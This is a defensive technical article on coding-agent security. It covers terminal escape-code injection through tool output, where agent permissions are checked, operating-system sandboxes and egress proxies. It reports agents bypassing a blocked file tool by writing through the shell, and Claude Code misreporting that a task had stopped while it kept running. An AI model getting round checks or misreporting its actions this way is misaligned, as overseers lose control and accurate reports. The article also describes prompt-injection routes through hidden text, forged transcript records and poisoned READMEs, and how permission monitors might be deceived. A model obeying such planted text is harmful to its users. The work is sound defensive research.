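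A filter must also run after the text is decoded. Harnesses often receive model answers in JSON, a text format that represents the escape character as `\u001b`. Those six characters are harmless on a screen, but decoding turns them into a real escape character, which a filter that ran earlier would have missed. Mindgard's *AnsiEscaped*, a security test for models, checks whether a model will write terminal codes in this kind of escaped form.

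Tool servers give attackers a more direct route. In April 2025, the security company Trail of Bits tested version 0.2.76 of Claude Code and found that it did not filter control codes from tool descriptions or tool output. The company's *Deceiving users with ANSI terminal codes in MCP* describes a tool that returned a few sentences about the user's computers. One sentence said that Windows users had to download Python packages from a particular server. Colour codes made that sentence white, so it was invisible on a white background. The model still received it and recommended the attacker's server when the user asked for help.

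White text would be easy to read in a dark window, but Trail of Bits also tried methods that do not depend on the background. One used cursor movements to write a false report of a clean security scan over a malicious instruction. Another cleared the screen after a longer instruction, then added blank lines so that the missing text seemed to have scrolled away. The tests covered only one early version of Claude Code, so they are weak evidence about the product today. They do show why reviewing a tool's output in a terminal is a poor way to judge what the model has read.

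OpenClaw, the open-source assistant that Pirch and colleagues tested, printed control codes from tool titles in its approval prompts and permission logs, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-35651* (2026). A malicious title could change what the user saw while deciding whether to allow an action. The flaw is rated medium severity (5.3) and affects versions 2026.2.13 to 2026.3.24.

OpenClaw's developers now clean titles as they enter the program, and they extended the filter to cover all CSI control sequences. OSV's *GHSA-4hmj-39m8-jwc7* (2026) lists the first corrected version as 2026.3.25 in its description but as 2026.3.28 in its version data. Users can avoid the discrepancy by installing 2026.3.28 or later.

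Claude HUD, an add-on that displays status information in Claude Code, turned the current folder and the address of a Git branch into clickable links without removing control characters from either. A folder name could therefore end the link early and start a new command. OSV's *CVE-2026-47090* (2026) lists forged prompts and clipboard writes among the possible effects and gives a low severity score of 2.4. The flaw affects versions up to 0.0.12, and the developer has since fixed it in the source code.

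Claude HUD needed escape sequences to print links, so a filter on its finished output would have had to separate the add-on's own codes from those in the folder name. It is simpler to clean each value before building the link, and to encode the address so that it cannot contain a terminator.

### Protections and their costs

In April 2026, MITRE updated CWE-150 with advice for language models. It recommends that programs neutralise or strip escape codes in a model's output before printing it, for example by allowing only printable characters and selected whitespace. MITRE rates the effectiveness of this measure as high. It gives a rating of "limited" to removing the codes from the vocabulary of the tokenizer, the software that converts text into tokens. A model could still build a code from several smaller tokens, and changing the tokenizer doesn't affect command output that the harness prints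 directly.

MITRE gives the carriage return as an example of a whitespace character that a program might allow. This character cannot start an escape sequence, but it moves the cursor to the start of the line, so the text after it can overwrite the text before it. A harness can convert carriage returns to newlines or work out for itself how the final line would look.

#### Visible notation

The most cautious filter replaces each control character with ordinary characters that represent it. In caret notation, `^[` stands for escape and `^H` for backspace. The standard command `cat -v` displays files this way, and iTerm2 has offered a similar "Literal Mode" since version 3.5.4, according to release notes reposted by 1PW (2024), in *iTerm2 for Mac*. The reader can then see the control characters, and the terminal emulator does not act on them.

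Showing control codes as visible text makes some output harder to read. A test report with many colours fills with codes, and a full-screen editor becomes unusable. Rehberger therefore recommends visible notation as the default, with an option to allow control codes where a program needs them.

Removing escape sequences makes text cleaner but can also mislead users. MITRE describes a program that removed them from a file name in a permission dialog but used the original name to grant access, so the user approved a different name from the one the program used. Showing escape sequences in visible notation works better for file names, commands and approval prompts, where the exact characters matter.

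#### Colour only

Colour helps people find errors and read code, so many harness developers will want to keep it. An allowlist can let colour codes through and discard everything else, including cursor movements, titles, links, clipboard writes and queries. It still has to restrict the colour codes, because the same family of codes that makes text red can also make it match the background or hide it altogether.

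A harness can solve this by allowing only a few colours that are easy to read in the user's window and showing every other colour as the default. It should also reset the style after each piece of outside text. Some detail is lost, for example in programs that use subtle shades, but the meaning of ordinary output rarely depends on it.

#### A parser instead of a pattern

Many filters find escape sequences by matching a pattern, which is easy to get wrong. OpenClaw's fix broadened its filter to cover full CSI sequences, so the earlier version evidently missed some of them. Output also arrives in pieces, and a filter that checks each piece separately can miss a sequence split between two. Removing one sequence may also join the characters around it into a new one.

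Trail of Bits suggests replacing every escape character in the text because, it says, every sequence that modern terminals recognise starts with one. This would have stopped its own examples, but the claim is too broad. Jennings (2003) quotes a question about character 155, which DEC terminals from at least the VT220 treat as short for escape followed by an opening bracket. In 2023, Kitty and WezTerm still accepted it by default.

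Deleting every byte with the value 155 would corrupt ordinary text, because in UTF-8, the usual encoding for text, that byte is also part of letters such as the Polish "ś". A filter has to decode the text into characters before looking for control characters. MITRE's general advice is likewise to decode input before validating it, and to decode it only once.

A parser does this more reliably. It reads characters in order and tracks whether it is inside a sequence, even when the sequence arrives in several pieces. It must end each sequence where the terminal emulator does, but old standards are unclear about where malformed sequences end. In the Git for Windows case, the program that displayed the history and the terminal emulator ended a hyperlink at different points. G-Research asks developers to follow the VT100's behaviour, which others have reconstructed in detail.

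Even a correct parser should not copy approved escape sequences from the input. It can record that a word was red and discard the original sequence, and the harness can then write its own sequence for red. This keeps unusual forms of the sequence from reaching the terminal emulator.

#### A virtual terminal for full-screen programs

Text editors and installation menus redraw the whole screen, so they need cursor movement. The harness can run such a program in a virtual terminal, a terminal emulator in memory that turns the output into a grid of characters. The harness then draws the grid in one part of the window, using its own control codes. The program can still show misleading text inside its area, but it cannot draw over an approval prompt elsewhere.

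Existing tools work on a similar principle. Mosh, a program for remote sessions, keeps a virtual terminal on the remote computer and sends screen changes instead of the original escape sequences. Tmux, which runs several sessions in one window, also interprets output before displaying it. But tmux has a setting that passes sequences through to the outer terminal emulator, and Leadbeater advises users to check it.

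The virtual terminal parses hostile text, so it is also part of the security perimeter. In tests that Solar Designer reported, screen, an older program similar to tmux, used at least one full processor core without finishing. A harness should therefore run the virtual terminal with few rights and stop it if it uses too much time or memory. The harness should also ignore requests from the program running in the virtual terminal to change the real window's title or clipboard.

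These filters don't work if a command can bypass the harness. On Unix systems, a program running under the developer's account can often open the developer's terminal device and write to it directly. The harness should give each command a separate pseudo-terminal, and the sandbox should deny commands access to the developer's terminal.

#### Safer settings and logs

Users and terminal developers can also disable the features that cause the worst effects. Few people would notice if title reports were disabled. Blocking clipboard writes is more inconvenient, because people use them to copy text from remote computers. Blocking every query would also affect programs that need harmless ones to adapt to the window. A sensible default is for the terminal to send no reply containing text chosen by the program, and to ask the user before changing the clipboard.

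Leadbeater published settings that add a second defence in the shell by making Zsh skip unexpected replies from the terminal, but he recommends updating the terminal emulator as well. The settings can fail if another program reads the beginning of a reply, because the shell then receives only the end and may not recognise it.

Logs need the same treatment because someone may display them months later in a different terminal emulator. Deleting the codes would make a log safe to read but would destroy evidence of an attack. JSON preserves the evidence by recording an escape character as `\u001b`, which does nothing when an ordinary program prints the file. A log viewer that decodes the JSON has to neutralise the escape character again before displaying the text.

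### One coloured string under three policies

Suppose the developer's test program prints this line, with ESC again standing for the escape character:

`2 tests ESC[31mfailedESC[0m`

The first code switches to red and the second restores the normal style. The line contains 14 visible characters and nine characters of code. What the developer and the model receive depends on the harness:

| Policy | The developer sees | The model receives |
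|---|---|---|
| Pass everything on | "2 tests failed", with the last word in red | The 14 visible characters and both codes |
| Use visible notation for both | `2 tests ^[[31mfailed^[[0m` | `2 tests ^[[31mfailed^[[0m` |
| Parse the line and keep only approved colours on the screen | "2 tests failed", with the last word in red | `2 tests failed` |

The third policy works best for this harmless line because the developer still sees the colour and the model receives no codes that it might copy into its answer.

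Now suppose a stranger changes red to the colour of the background. Under the first policy, the developer sees "2 tests" while the model also reads "failed". Visible notation shows both of them the word and the code. Under the third policy, the word appears in the normal colour if the list allows only readable colours. If the list allows every colour, the developer misses the word, and the model's copy contains no sign that it was hidden. A harness that removes codes should therefore tell the model that it did so and record the removal in the log.

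The difference between the three policies would be clearer with a clipboard write. The terminal emulator might execute it under the first policy, the developer would see it as text under the second, and the harness would discard it under the third.

Cursor movement makes it harder to decide which text to send to the model. An installer may redraw a progress bar hundreds of times, and the developer sees only the latest version. Sending every version to the model wastes tokens. Sending only the final grid from a virtual terminal gives the model and the developer the same text, but both may miss an error that the program has overwritten. The harness can keep the full output in a log and give the model a way to read it when needed.

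All three policies deliver the word "failed" to the model, and they would also have delivered an instruction if the stranger had written one. Neutralising control codes protects the terminal and its reader, but it does not prevent prompt injection. Removing the codes does not remove invisible Unicode characters either.

### Who should neutralise the text?

Developers of command-line tools often regard neutralising special characters as someone else's job. G-Research reported that nslookup, Microsoft's tool for looking up internet names, often printed such characters without neutralising them, but Microsoft did not consider this a vulnerability. Leadbeater was also unable to convince the developers of top, a program that lists running processes, that its output was a security problem. The developers' position is reasonable, since the terminal emulator, not the tool, turns the characters into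 actions. Some tools, such as `cat`, also have to reproduce a file exactly because other programs may read the output.

Applications need these features, and a terminal emulator cannot judge whether red text or a moving cursor is meant to deceive. Its developers can therefore defend displaying deceptive text, but not letting the emulator send replies that run commands. Leadbeater compares a terminal to a web browser because both handle untrusted input. A browser would be considered defective if a page could type into the user's shell, whichever website the page came from. Fixing the terminal emulator also protects every tool that runs in it, including those whose developers never release an update.

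Unlike the terminal emulator, the harness can distinguish text from a command, a tool server, the model and its own interface. It can therefore keep outside text away from the approval prompt and preserve colour where it is useful. It cannot protect a developer who prints the same README in another window, so the terminal emulator still has to be safe without the harness.

A terminal emulator should never treat displayed text as the user's keystrokes. A harness should neutralise all text it did not generate itself, including output from an otherwise trusted model. A tool that inserts file names or addresses into its own escape sequences, as Claude HUD does, has to clean those values first, because no later program can reliably identify the intended characters in a finished sequence.

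## Where are an agent's permissions actually checked?

A harness that neutralises every control code can still run a harmful command. Whether the command succeeds depends on where the system checks permissions, which often differs between tools.

### What the user's full rights include

A coding agent normally has all its user's rights because a process (a running program) passes its user identity to any process it starts. The harness runs as the developer, and so do the shell, the test suite the shell starts and any program the tests start. The kernel has no record that a model requested any of this.

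Without a sandbox, the agent can read the developer's login keys and other projects, and change the files that configure the developer's shell. Li and colleagues compare this position to ring 0, the processor's privilege level for the kernel, because everything the model outputs has the same full authority. The comparison is accurate in that the agent has no internal privilege levels, but it exaggerates the agent's power over the machine. An agent running in an ordinary account still can't change protected system files or read other users' private files. These limits do little to protect a developer who works alone, because almost everything worth stealing belongs to the account the agent runs in.

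### A check in a tool and a check on a process

Suppose the harness offers the model a tool that edits files and another that runs shell commands. To keep changes inside the workspace, its developers add a check to the editing tool. The tool resolves relative steps such as `..` (the parent folder) and symbolic links (entries that point to another location) to find the file's real location, called the canonical path. If that path is outside the workspace, the tool refuses the request.

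Even a perfect version of this check does not cover the shell, which opens files itself. A filter on shell commands helps only a little, because many commands have the same effect. For example, a rule against `rm`, the standard command for deleting files, does not stop a short Python program that deletes the same file. A command such as "run the tests" is even harder to filter, because the files it opens depend on the test code.

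A kernel rule does cover the tests, because it applies to a process and all its descendants.

| Place of the check | Editing tool | Shell command | Programs the command starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt | Only if the model obeys | Only if the model obeys | No |
| Path check in the editing tool | Yes | No | No |
| Filter on command lines | No | Partly | No |
| Kernel rule on a process and its descendants | Yes, if the tool runs under the rule | Yes | Yes |

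A check in a tool can also come too early, because another process may replace a folder with a symbolic link after the tool checks the path but before it writes the file. Li and colleagues note that older security tools that intercepted system calls failed because of timing flaws, and that hooks on an agent's tool calls have the same weakness.

In *Cuckoo Attack*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested nine combinations of code editor and built-in agent. Four let the agent edit files anywhere the user could, and five confined edits to the workspace. The same agent could have different limits in different editors. For example, GitHub Copilot was confined to the workspace in VS Code but not in the JetBrains editors.

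These limits generally applied to file edits but not to terminal commands. In one test, a tampered README told each agent to add a command to a configuration file. Editing the file directly worked in six of the nine combinations, and using a terminal command worked in all nine. The products have changed since 2025, so the counts may no longer hold, but Li and colleagues found a similar gap in command-line agents in 2026. A workspace limit would not always have helped, because some of these configuration files are inside the workspace.

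### Which operating-system protections agents have

Li and colleagues found many similar gaps when they compared agents with their list of 116 operating-system mechanisms in 19 groups. Their evidence came mainly from agents' documentation, source code and the research literature. Because they drew the list from textbooks, they could record protections that agents lack entirely, which a list of known attacks could miss.

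| Verdict | Meaning | Mechanisms |
|---|---|---|
| Isomorphic | Works much as it does in an operating system | 11 |
| Degraded | Exists, but depends on the model's obedience or on a check that another route avoids | 26 |
| Missing | No counterpart found | 65 |
| Mutated | Exists, but behaves differently | 14 |

Nine of the 116 also count as "novel" because they involve a problem that operating systems don't have, such as a resource that costs money each time a program uses it.

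Seven of the 11 mechanisms that carried over intact are ordinary functions, such as reading a file. The other four are protections: hooks, separate memory for each process, virtual machines and sandboxes. All four act where the agent meets the host computer, not between parts of the agent. The gaps include nine of the 12 file mechanisms and all six limits on resource use. Li and colleagues consider "degraded" the most dangerous verdict because the system appears protected. A workspace rule that only the editing tool enforces gets this verdict.

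The total of 65 is a poor measure of risk because it counts a missing debugger the same as a missing privilege boundary, and sandboxing the whole agent does not change the total. The evidence is also uneven, because 84 of the 116 verdicts rest on the researchers' own analysis of documentation and design.

The experiments tested 25 mechanisms. Sixteen results matched the original analysis, seven made it more precise and two changed a verdict from missing to degraded. Li and colleagues calculate that at least half of the 116 would still be missing if the untested verdicts changed at the same rate. But they chose the 25 partly because documentation could not settle their verdicts, so there is little reason to expect the same rate among the untested verdicts.

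### How the experiments worked

The thirteen experiments used fixed versions of three command-line agents: Claude Code 2.1.289, Codex CLI 0.160.0 and Google's Gemini CLI 0.62.0. Each run began in a fresh container with no route to the internet. The experiments tested three permission modes separately: the default, an "edits" mode that is more permissive about file changes, and a "bypass" mode that turns off the usual restrictions.

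In scripted runs, a script replaced the model and issued fixed tool calls to test whether the harness would block an action that any model might request. In real-model runs, a model chose the actions, which showed whether the risky behaviour happened in practice. Li and colleagues ran each real-model combination five times.

Results were judged from the files and processes in the container, because tool output could be wrong. For example, one tool printed "deleted" after the harness had refused the command. An action counted as blocked only after a check confirmed that the agent had attempted it.

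A scripted run behaves the same way each time, so one success proves that the harness allows an action. Five runs with a real model give only a rough estimate of how often a behaviour occurs. If it occurs in all *n* runs, the lower end of the 95% Wilson interval, a standard range for an unknown rate, is *n*/(*n* + 3.84), so with five runs the true rate could be as low as 57%. Likewise, a behaviour that never occurred in five runs could have a true rate as high as 43%. The difference between zero and one run out of five is therefore too small to rank products by.

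All three agents used the same OpenAI model, gpt-6.1-sol. This makes the harnesses easier to compare, but Claude Code might behave differently with one of Anthropic's models. The agents also ran without their interactive interface, so the experiments do not show which actions a person would have rejected at an approval prompt.

### What the three agents could do

The table gives the main results. Rows marked "real model" show what the model did in five runs, and the other rows show what the harness allowed. A sub-agent is an agent that another agent starts to handle part of a task.

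| Test | Claude Code | Codex CLI | Gemini CLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| File tool writes outside the workspace in bypass mode | Yes | Yes | No |
| Shell writes outside the workspace in bypass mode | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Shell contacts an internal server | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Real model contacts that server | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Agent changes its own settings | Bypass mode | Bypass mode | Bypass and edits modes |
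| Agent rewrites its own transcript in bypass mode | Yes | Yes | No |
| Resumed session loads a forged record | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sub-agent has its parent's write access | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Process reads another process's environment variables | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Real model prints a secret from those variables when asked to read it | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

#### Files and network

Gemini CLI has the strictest file tool of the three. The tool blocked writes outside the workspace even in bypass mode, and neither `..` nor a symbolic link got around the check. But in all five real-model runs, the model wrote the file through the shell instead, in four of them after the file tool had blocked the write. No attacker was involved, and the model used the shell to finish its task.

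Li and colleagues say that none of the agents' path checks applies once the agent uses a shell command, but their reported results support this only for bypass mode. In the default and edits modes, Codex CLI relies on a kernel sandbox, which checks the process, and Claude Code relies on an approval prompt. Both worked in those modes. Bypass mode removes Codex CLI's sandbox.

The network results follow the same pattern. Claude Code and Gemini CLI have web-fetch tools that check the destination, but a shell command could reach an internal server under all three agents. Codex CLI has no web-fetch tool, so its model used the shell, which may explain why it reached the server every time. Under Claude Code, the model never tried to reach the server, so the zero result is not evidence of a block. The harnesses gave the same model different prompts and tools, and the researchers did not test which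 differences mattered.

#### Settings, notes and transcripts

All three agents could write to their own settings files, though the experiment did not show that the harness would adopt the changes. The result still weakens Li and colleagues' own rating of hooks as tamper-proof, because hooks are tamper-proof only if the agent cannot edit the files that define them.

The transcript experiment tested whether a harness checks the origin of a saved conversation before resuming it. The researchers added a forged record in the correct format, and all three harnesses passed it to the model as a message from the user in all 24 runs. The harnesses ignored a badly formatted record in all 18 control runs. The researchers' first attempt had also used the wrong format, and without a second attempt they might have wrongly concluded that the harnesses block forged records.

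Text from a README normally reaches the model as tool output, but in a forged record it would appear to come from the developer, which could give it more weight. Planting the record requires write access to the user's files, so Li and colleagues do not consider the behaviour an exploit. But an agent in bypass mode has that access, and a successful prompt injection could plausibly make it forge a record for the next session, though the researchers did not test this. A filter stopped Gemini CLI from rewriting its transcript, but only because of the form of the command.

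None of the three agents restored a session's permission mode when resuming it, so an old session does not silently return to bypass mode. However, text that an agent wrote to a memory file came back in the next session's input as instructions, and notes in the user's general memory file appeared in every project. Deleting a note left a copy in the transcript.

The model sometimes made up for a missing check. Only Claude Code's own file-writing tool rejected a write based on an outdated copy of a file, but the model preserved the newer changes in all 99 valid real-model runs by rereading the file or adding to it. In another test, a false date in a note never affected the model's actions because the model checked the system clock, but it accepted a false time from a tool in all 15 runs. Rereading files and checking the clock reduce accidents, but the harness does not enforce either, and another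 model may not do them.

#### Sub-agents and other processes

In all 45 runs of the sub-agent test, the sub-agent could write outside the workspace exactly when its parent could, so delegating a task did not reduce the permissions it ran with. A sub-agent that only has to summarise a stranger's documentation could still change files if its parent could.

The parent also has to identify who wrote each report it receives. The harness labels reports with their sender, and the researchers made a sub-agent include a false label in its text. Claude Code rewrote the false label and Gemini CLI enclosed the report in JSON, so the label did not look genuine in either. In Codex CLI, it looked the same as a real one. The test did not measure whether the parent would treat it as real.

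Trying to stop a task does not always end the task's access. Claude Code reported that it had stopped a background task, but the process kept running. Codex CLI stopped the right process, and Gemini CLI had no tool for stopping one.

When asked to read a secret from another process's environment variables, Gemini CLI's model read the value and then hid it in the printed answer. The harness had not blocked the read, so a program from a hostile repository could have read the same value and sent it elsewhere.

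#### Models that approve actions

Claude Code and Codex CLI can use a model as a permission monitor to decide whether an agent's action may proceed. Li and colleagues tested what happens when the monitor gives no usable answer. They simulated a malformed reply, an empty reply, a server error, a dropped connection and 100 seconds of silence. In all five cases, both harnesses retried for one to three minutes and then blocked the action, which engineers call failing closed.

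Codex CLI's monitor approved all 30 harmless actions, and Claude Code's approved 14 of the 15 that reached it. It classified the other, an action on a test file, as "irreversible local destruction" and returned a message that the agent could try another tool. That advice would be risky after a justified refusal, because another tool may not have the same check. Claude Code's monitor used 30,000 to 180,000 input tokens per action, compared with about 6,000 for Codex CLI's.

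The researchers did not try to make a monitor approve a harmful action, so the results don't show how well the monitors resist deception. Both monitors read the text of the proposed action, which the agent's model may have written after reading a hostile README. Codex CLI's monitor also reads tool output and the agent's justification, and its verdict goes into a file that the agent can change. Failing closed blocks actions when a monitor is unavailable, but a working monitor could still approve a harmful action because of a persuasive false explanation.

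### When the harness runs an environment variable

The harness also runs its own commands, and checks on the model's tool calls do not cover them. NVD's *CVE-2026-35020 Detail* describes a flaw in how Claude Code and the Claude Agent SDK, Anthropic's toolkit for building agents, ran such commands. Code that looks up commands and opens terminal windows inserted the value of an environment variable, TERMINAL, into a shell command. Because shells give some characters a special meaning, such as the start of another command, an attacker who controlled the variable could run any command with the user's rights.

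The flaw could take effect during normal use or through a deep link, a link that opens an application. VulnCheck, the company that supplied the CVE entry, rates the flaw's severity 8.6 out of 10, or high. NVD has not published its own rating. The attack requires local access, and someone who can change the variables in a developer's session can often already run commands there. The flaw is more serious if the variables come from a less trusted source, such as a project's settings file that an automated build service loads.

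The usual fix for this kind of flaw is to start the program directly and pass the value as a single argument, so that no shell interprets it. The harness can also reject any value that is not the name of a known terminal emulator. Better instructions to the model would not have helped, because the flaw did not depend on the model's output. A kernel rule that covered the harness as well as its tools would have limited the damage.

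### One check for every route

A permission rule protects a resource only as well as the least protected route to it. The safest place for the check is a point that every route must pass through, outside the model and beyond the agent's control. For local files, that point is the kernel. The harness, the shell, local tool servers and sub-agents should all run under a kernel rule that allows writes only in the workspace and a few other necessary folders. The editing tool can keep its own check, which gives the model a clearer error message, but security no longer depends on it. The kernel rule should stay in place when approval prompts are turned off.

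One network rule should likewise cover every process, whether it uses a fetch tool or the shell. The rule should check the IP address when the connection opens, because the same domain name can later resolve to a different address.

Li and colleagues use Anderson's three requirements for a reference monitor to compare 11 kinds of defence. Rules in the system prompt meet none of them. Sandboxes on the host meet all three, as do two kinds of policy that software enforces outside the model. But Li and colleagues count a defence as verifiable if someone can check its policy in advance, which is more lenient than Anderson's requirement that the whole mechanism be small enough to analyse. The modern kernel that enforces a sandbox's rules is far larger than the operating system Anderson rejected, and is harder to verify than the rules themselves. A sandbox is still much easier to reason about than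 whether a model will follow its instructions.

Settings and transcripts need protection from the agent's own commands, even if they are in a folder the agent can otherwise use. Li and colleagues want the harness to ask the user again before it restores a session's scheduled tasks. The harness can also attach a cryptographic code to each saved record, using a key that the agent's tools cannot read. This would expose later changes to the record, but it would not make the original content trustworthy, since the harness could have accurately recorded a hostile README.

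Sub-agents should start with only the permissions their task requires, and never more than their parent has. Other processes can have narrower rules too. An installer may need to contact a package registry, the online service that supplies packages, while the project's tests may need no network access. With separate rules, the installer can have that access without also giving it to test code written by a stranger.

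Kernel rules cannot enforce every permission. For example, they cannot distinguish a request to read a GitHub issue from one to delete a repository when the connection is encrypted. That check belongs in the program that holds the GitHub credential, because the program can allow the first request and refuse the second. This works only if the shell and the other tools have no copy of the credential.

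## What do operating-system sandboxes and virtual machines confine?

A sandbox is a set of limits that the operating system or a virtual machine enforces on what a process can read, write or contact. A kernel rule that covers every process an agent starts is usually part of a sandbox. Sandboxes differ in which of these actions they limit. Some popular ones stop a command from changing the developer's private files but still let it read them.

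Suppose one of the tests in the stranger's test suite is hostile. It tries to read the developer's private SSH key, add a line to the shell profile (a file of commands that the shell runs whenever it starts) and connect to an unknown server.

### Linux: namespaces, Landlock and seccomp

Linux has no single sandbox. Its kernel offers several kinds of restriction, and other programs combine them.

A namespace gives a group of processes its own view of one part of the system, such as the folders or the network. Claude Code, Codex and the code editor Zed all use Bubblewrap, a small program that sets up namespaces and then runs a command in them:

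1. It creates the namespaces, including one for folders that starts out empty.
2. It attaches the folders that the command needs, each as read-only or writable.
3. If the command should have no network access, it adds a network namespace with no outside connection.
4. It starts the command, and any program the command starts stays in the same namespaces.

If Bubblewrap does not attach a file, the tests cannot find or open it. If it attaches the file as read-only, the tests can read it but not change it.

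The kernel enforces this view, but the harness chooses the folders, so a mistake in the harness can open the wrong one. Zed describes a timing flaw like those in path checks. A user approves write access to a folder, and another process replaces the folder with a link before Bubblewrap attaches it. Zed's sandbox detects the change and refuses to run the command. The general fix is to open the approved folder once and attach it without looking up its name again.

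With Landlock, a process gives the kernel a list of folders and the actions allowed in each, then permanently applies those rules to itself. Every program it starts inherits these rules and can only make them stricter. Files outside those folders may still be visible, but the kernel blocks the process from opening them.

Seccomp filters system calls. The process installs a small filter, which the kernel runs before each call to decide whether to allow it. The filter can read the type of call and its numeric arguments, but not the memory where a file's name is stored. Seccomp can therefore block a type of system call, but it cannot single out one key file to protect.

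*Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents* (Haugland, 2026) describes how the code editor Cursor combines seccomp, which blocks unsafe system calls, with Landlock, which limits file access. Users can also list files that the agent must not see, and Cursor replaces these with locked copies in a layered view of the workspace. Finding and replacing these files is the slowest part of its Linux sandbox.

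Namespaces, Landlock and seccomp depend on the host's kernel and on any service that a confined command can contact. Many Linux services listen on Unix sockets, which connect programs on the same computer and often appear as files. Anthropic warns that a command with access to the socket of Docker, a program that manages containers, effectively has access to the host. Claude Code can block Unix sockets with a seccomp filter, but the filter is optional and users may have to install it.

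### macOS and Windows

On a Mac, the harness writes a profile and passes it with the command to the program `sandbox-exec`. Seatbelt, the sandbox in the macOS kernel, applies the profile to the command and all its descendants. A profile can refer to folders, single files, patterns of file names and network connections. The kernel checks the path when a process tries to use a file, so Cursor does not have to prepare locked copies as it does on Linux.

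Apple deprecated `sandbox-exec` in 2016, meaning developers should no longer rely on it. Haugland reports that Cursor chose it anyway because the alternatives were worse. Apple's App Sandbox would have required Cursor to sign every program an agent might run, containers run only Linux programs, and virtual machines started too slowly and used too much memory. Google's Chrome browser still uses Seatbelt, so removing it would break important software.

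Mac applications can send each other requests called Apple Events, so a command confined by Seatbelt could also request that an unconfined application start a program. Claude Code blocks Apple Events by default. Some login tools don't work without them, but Anthropic says that allowing them removes the isolation of code execution.

Windows has no convenient equivalent. According to Haugland, most of its sandboxing features suit browsers better than general developer tools. Cursor, Zed and Claude Code therefore use their Linux sandboxes inside WSL2, Microsoft's Linux environment for Windows. On Windows outside WSL2, Claude Code runs commands without a sandbox.

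Before OpenAI built a native Windows sandbox for Codex, Windows users had to approve nearly every command or give Codex full access, according to Wiesen's *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*. Windows gives each process an access token that records its identity and privileges, and each file has a list of identities that may use it. OpenAI's first design added an artificial identity to the token and gave that identity write access only to the workspace and a few chosen folders (InfoQ, 2026). With this token, Windows allows a write only if both the user and the artificial identity have permission.

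The current design, which OpenAI calls "elevated", runs commands under two separate local accounts, and firewall rules block network access for only one of them. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Sandbox Internals*, adds that the token for these accounts lacks most Windows privileges.

A fallback mode called "unelevated" still runs commands under a restricted version of the user's own token. Vaughan (2026) points out that this mode has no firewall rules, so its network block depends on settings in the command's environment, which a hostile program may ignore. Vaughan adds that the mode cannot prevent writes to folders that are open to everyone, as some temporary folders are.

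### Containers, gVisor and microVMs

A container also uses namespaces, and it limits memory and processor time. It usually has its own set of system files and lasts longer than one command. Because it shares the host's kernel, a flaw in that kernel can let a program escape. On a Mac, products such as Docker Desktop run containers inside a Linux virtual machine, so a program that escapes the container still has to escape the virtual machine.

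gVisor puts a second kernel between the container and the host. It is an ordinary program that answers most of the container's system calls itself. When the tests ask to open a file, gVisor decides what they see and makes only a limited set of requests to the host's kernel. A hostile test can then reach much less of that kernel, but an error in gVisor becomes a security problem. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, the company uses gVisor on its own servers when its chat service, claude.ai, runs code.

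A microVM is a small virtual machine with a reduced Linux kernel. A program called a virtual machine monitor uses the processor's virtualisation features to give this kernel separate memory and a few simulated devices, such as a disk and a network card. The tests run under this kernel, and if they take control of it, they still have to break out of the monitor to reach the host. This isolation depends on the monitor, the processor and the host's kernel working correctly.

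The extra separation adds overhead, but how much depends on the product. Cohen and Fogel (2026), in *Your AI Agent Will Run Untrusted Code. Now What?*, compared 14 sandbox products for the security company Pillar. They list start-up times of about 90 milliseconds for one company's containers and 150 milliseconds for another's microVMs. Both are hosted services, so these figures don't contradict Haugland's complaint about virtual machines on Macs, for which he gives no measurements.

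Stronger isolation does not protect what is already inside the sandbox. Cohen and Fogel argue that a microVM containing cloud credentials is not much safer than a container with the same credentials.

### Which layer stops the hostile test?

The table shows what each mechanism can do about the three attempts when the harness configures it for that purpose.

| Mechanism | Read the SSH key | Change the shell profile | Contact an unknown server |
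|---|---|---|---|
| Bubblewrap | Fails if the key's folder is not attached | Fails if the home folder is absent or read-only | Fails in a network namespace with no outside connection |
| Landlock | Fails if no rule allows the read | Fails if no rule allows the write | Cannot select servers by name |
| Seccomp | Cannot single out the file | Cannot single out the file | Fails if the filter blocks all network calls |
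| Seatbelt | Fails if the profile denies the read | Fails if the profile denies the write | Fails if the profile denies the connection |
| Container, with or without gVisor | Fails if the key is not shared | Affects only the container's own profile, unless the home folder is shared | Depends on the network rules |
| MicroVM | Fails if the key is not shared | Affects only the virtual machine's own profile, unless the home folder is shared | Depends on the network rules |

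The default settings in real products are looser. On Linux with Claude Code's sandbox enabled, Bubblewrap stops the write to the shell profile and the network namespace stops the connection. The test can still read the SSH key, because Claude Code lets sandboxed commands read the whole computer, including credential files, unless the user denies access to them. According to OpenAI's *Permissions*, Codex's workspace profile allows writes only in the workspace and temporary folders, and users can set up a profile that denies reads of chosen paths.

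The network block keeps the test from sending the key out directly. But the test can print the key, and the harness then adds it to the model's input and sends it to the model's provider. Cohen and Fogel treat anything a command prints as data that may leave. Hostile instructions could also lead the model to repeat the key in a web request through a tool outside the sandbox. Denying the test read access to the key is safer, because the test then cannot print it.

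File limits and network limits support each other, as Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains. An agent with network access can send out any key it can read, and an agent that can write anywhere can gain network access by altering a program or setting outside the sandbox.

### Egress control through a proxy

Turning off the network altogether would stop the agent from installing packages. Egress control, a rule on which network destinations a process may reach, lets the installer contact its package registry without opening the rest of the internet. The kernel deals in numerical addresses, whereas people usually write these rules with names. Harnesses therefore tend to use a proxy, a program that makes connections on behalf of others. In Claude Code, it works like this:

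1. The sandbox removes the command's direct route to the network.
2. Environment variables tell the command where to find the proxy, which runs outside the sandbox.
3. The command asks the proxy to connect to a server by name.
4. The proxy compares the name with its lists of allowed and denied domains. If the name is on neither list, the harness normally asks the user.
5. The proxy looks up the server's address, refuses local addresses that the user has not allowed, and opens the connection.

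The first step provides the security, because a hostile test that ignores the environment variables has no route out. Legitimate programs that ignore them, including most database drivers and plain SSH, can't reach even an allowed server.

The proxy's main weakness is that it doesn't verify the domain name a program gives it. Most web traffic uses TLS, which encrypts the contents, and Claude Code's proxy doesn't decrypt it by default. A program may therefore be able to name an allowed domain and reach a different site behind the same hosting service. For users who need more protection, Anthropic recommends a proxy that decrypts and inspects traffic.

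The address a domain name points to can also change between the check and the connection. Codex checks the address first, but OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* says this reduces the risk without removing it, and advises users who expect hostile name servers to add a lower-level control. Codex's proxy is off by default, so enabling network access alone gives commands unrestricted access to the network.

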